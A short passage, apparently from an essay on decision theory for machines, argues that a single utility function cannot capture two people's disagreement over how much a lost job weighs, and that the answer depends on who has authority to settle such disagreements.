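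The programmer gives a lost job a weight of 0.1, and the colleague gives it 0.5. He narrowly prefers the restart, at 0.91 to 0.90, and she prefers the copy. If a small improvement raises the copy's value to 0.905, they still disagree. A single utility function can't represent this disagreement. It could rate the two acts as equal before the improvement, but it would then have to rank the copy higher afterwards. An agent that treats the question as open needs a set of utility functions, or a rule for when to ask.

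If whoever is responsible for the machine settles on a weight of 0.3, though, a single function can represent that decision. So whether a utility function could work depends partly on whether anyone has the authority to settle such disagreements and whether the people affected accept the result.
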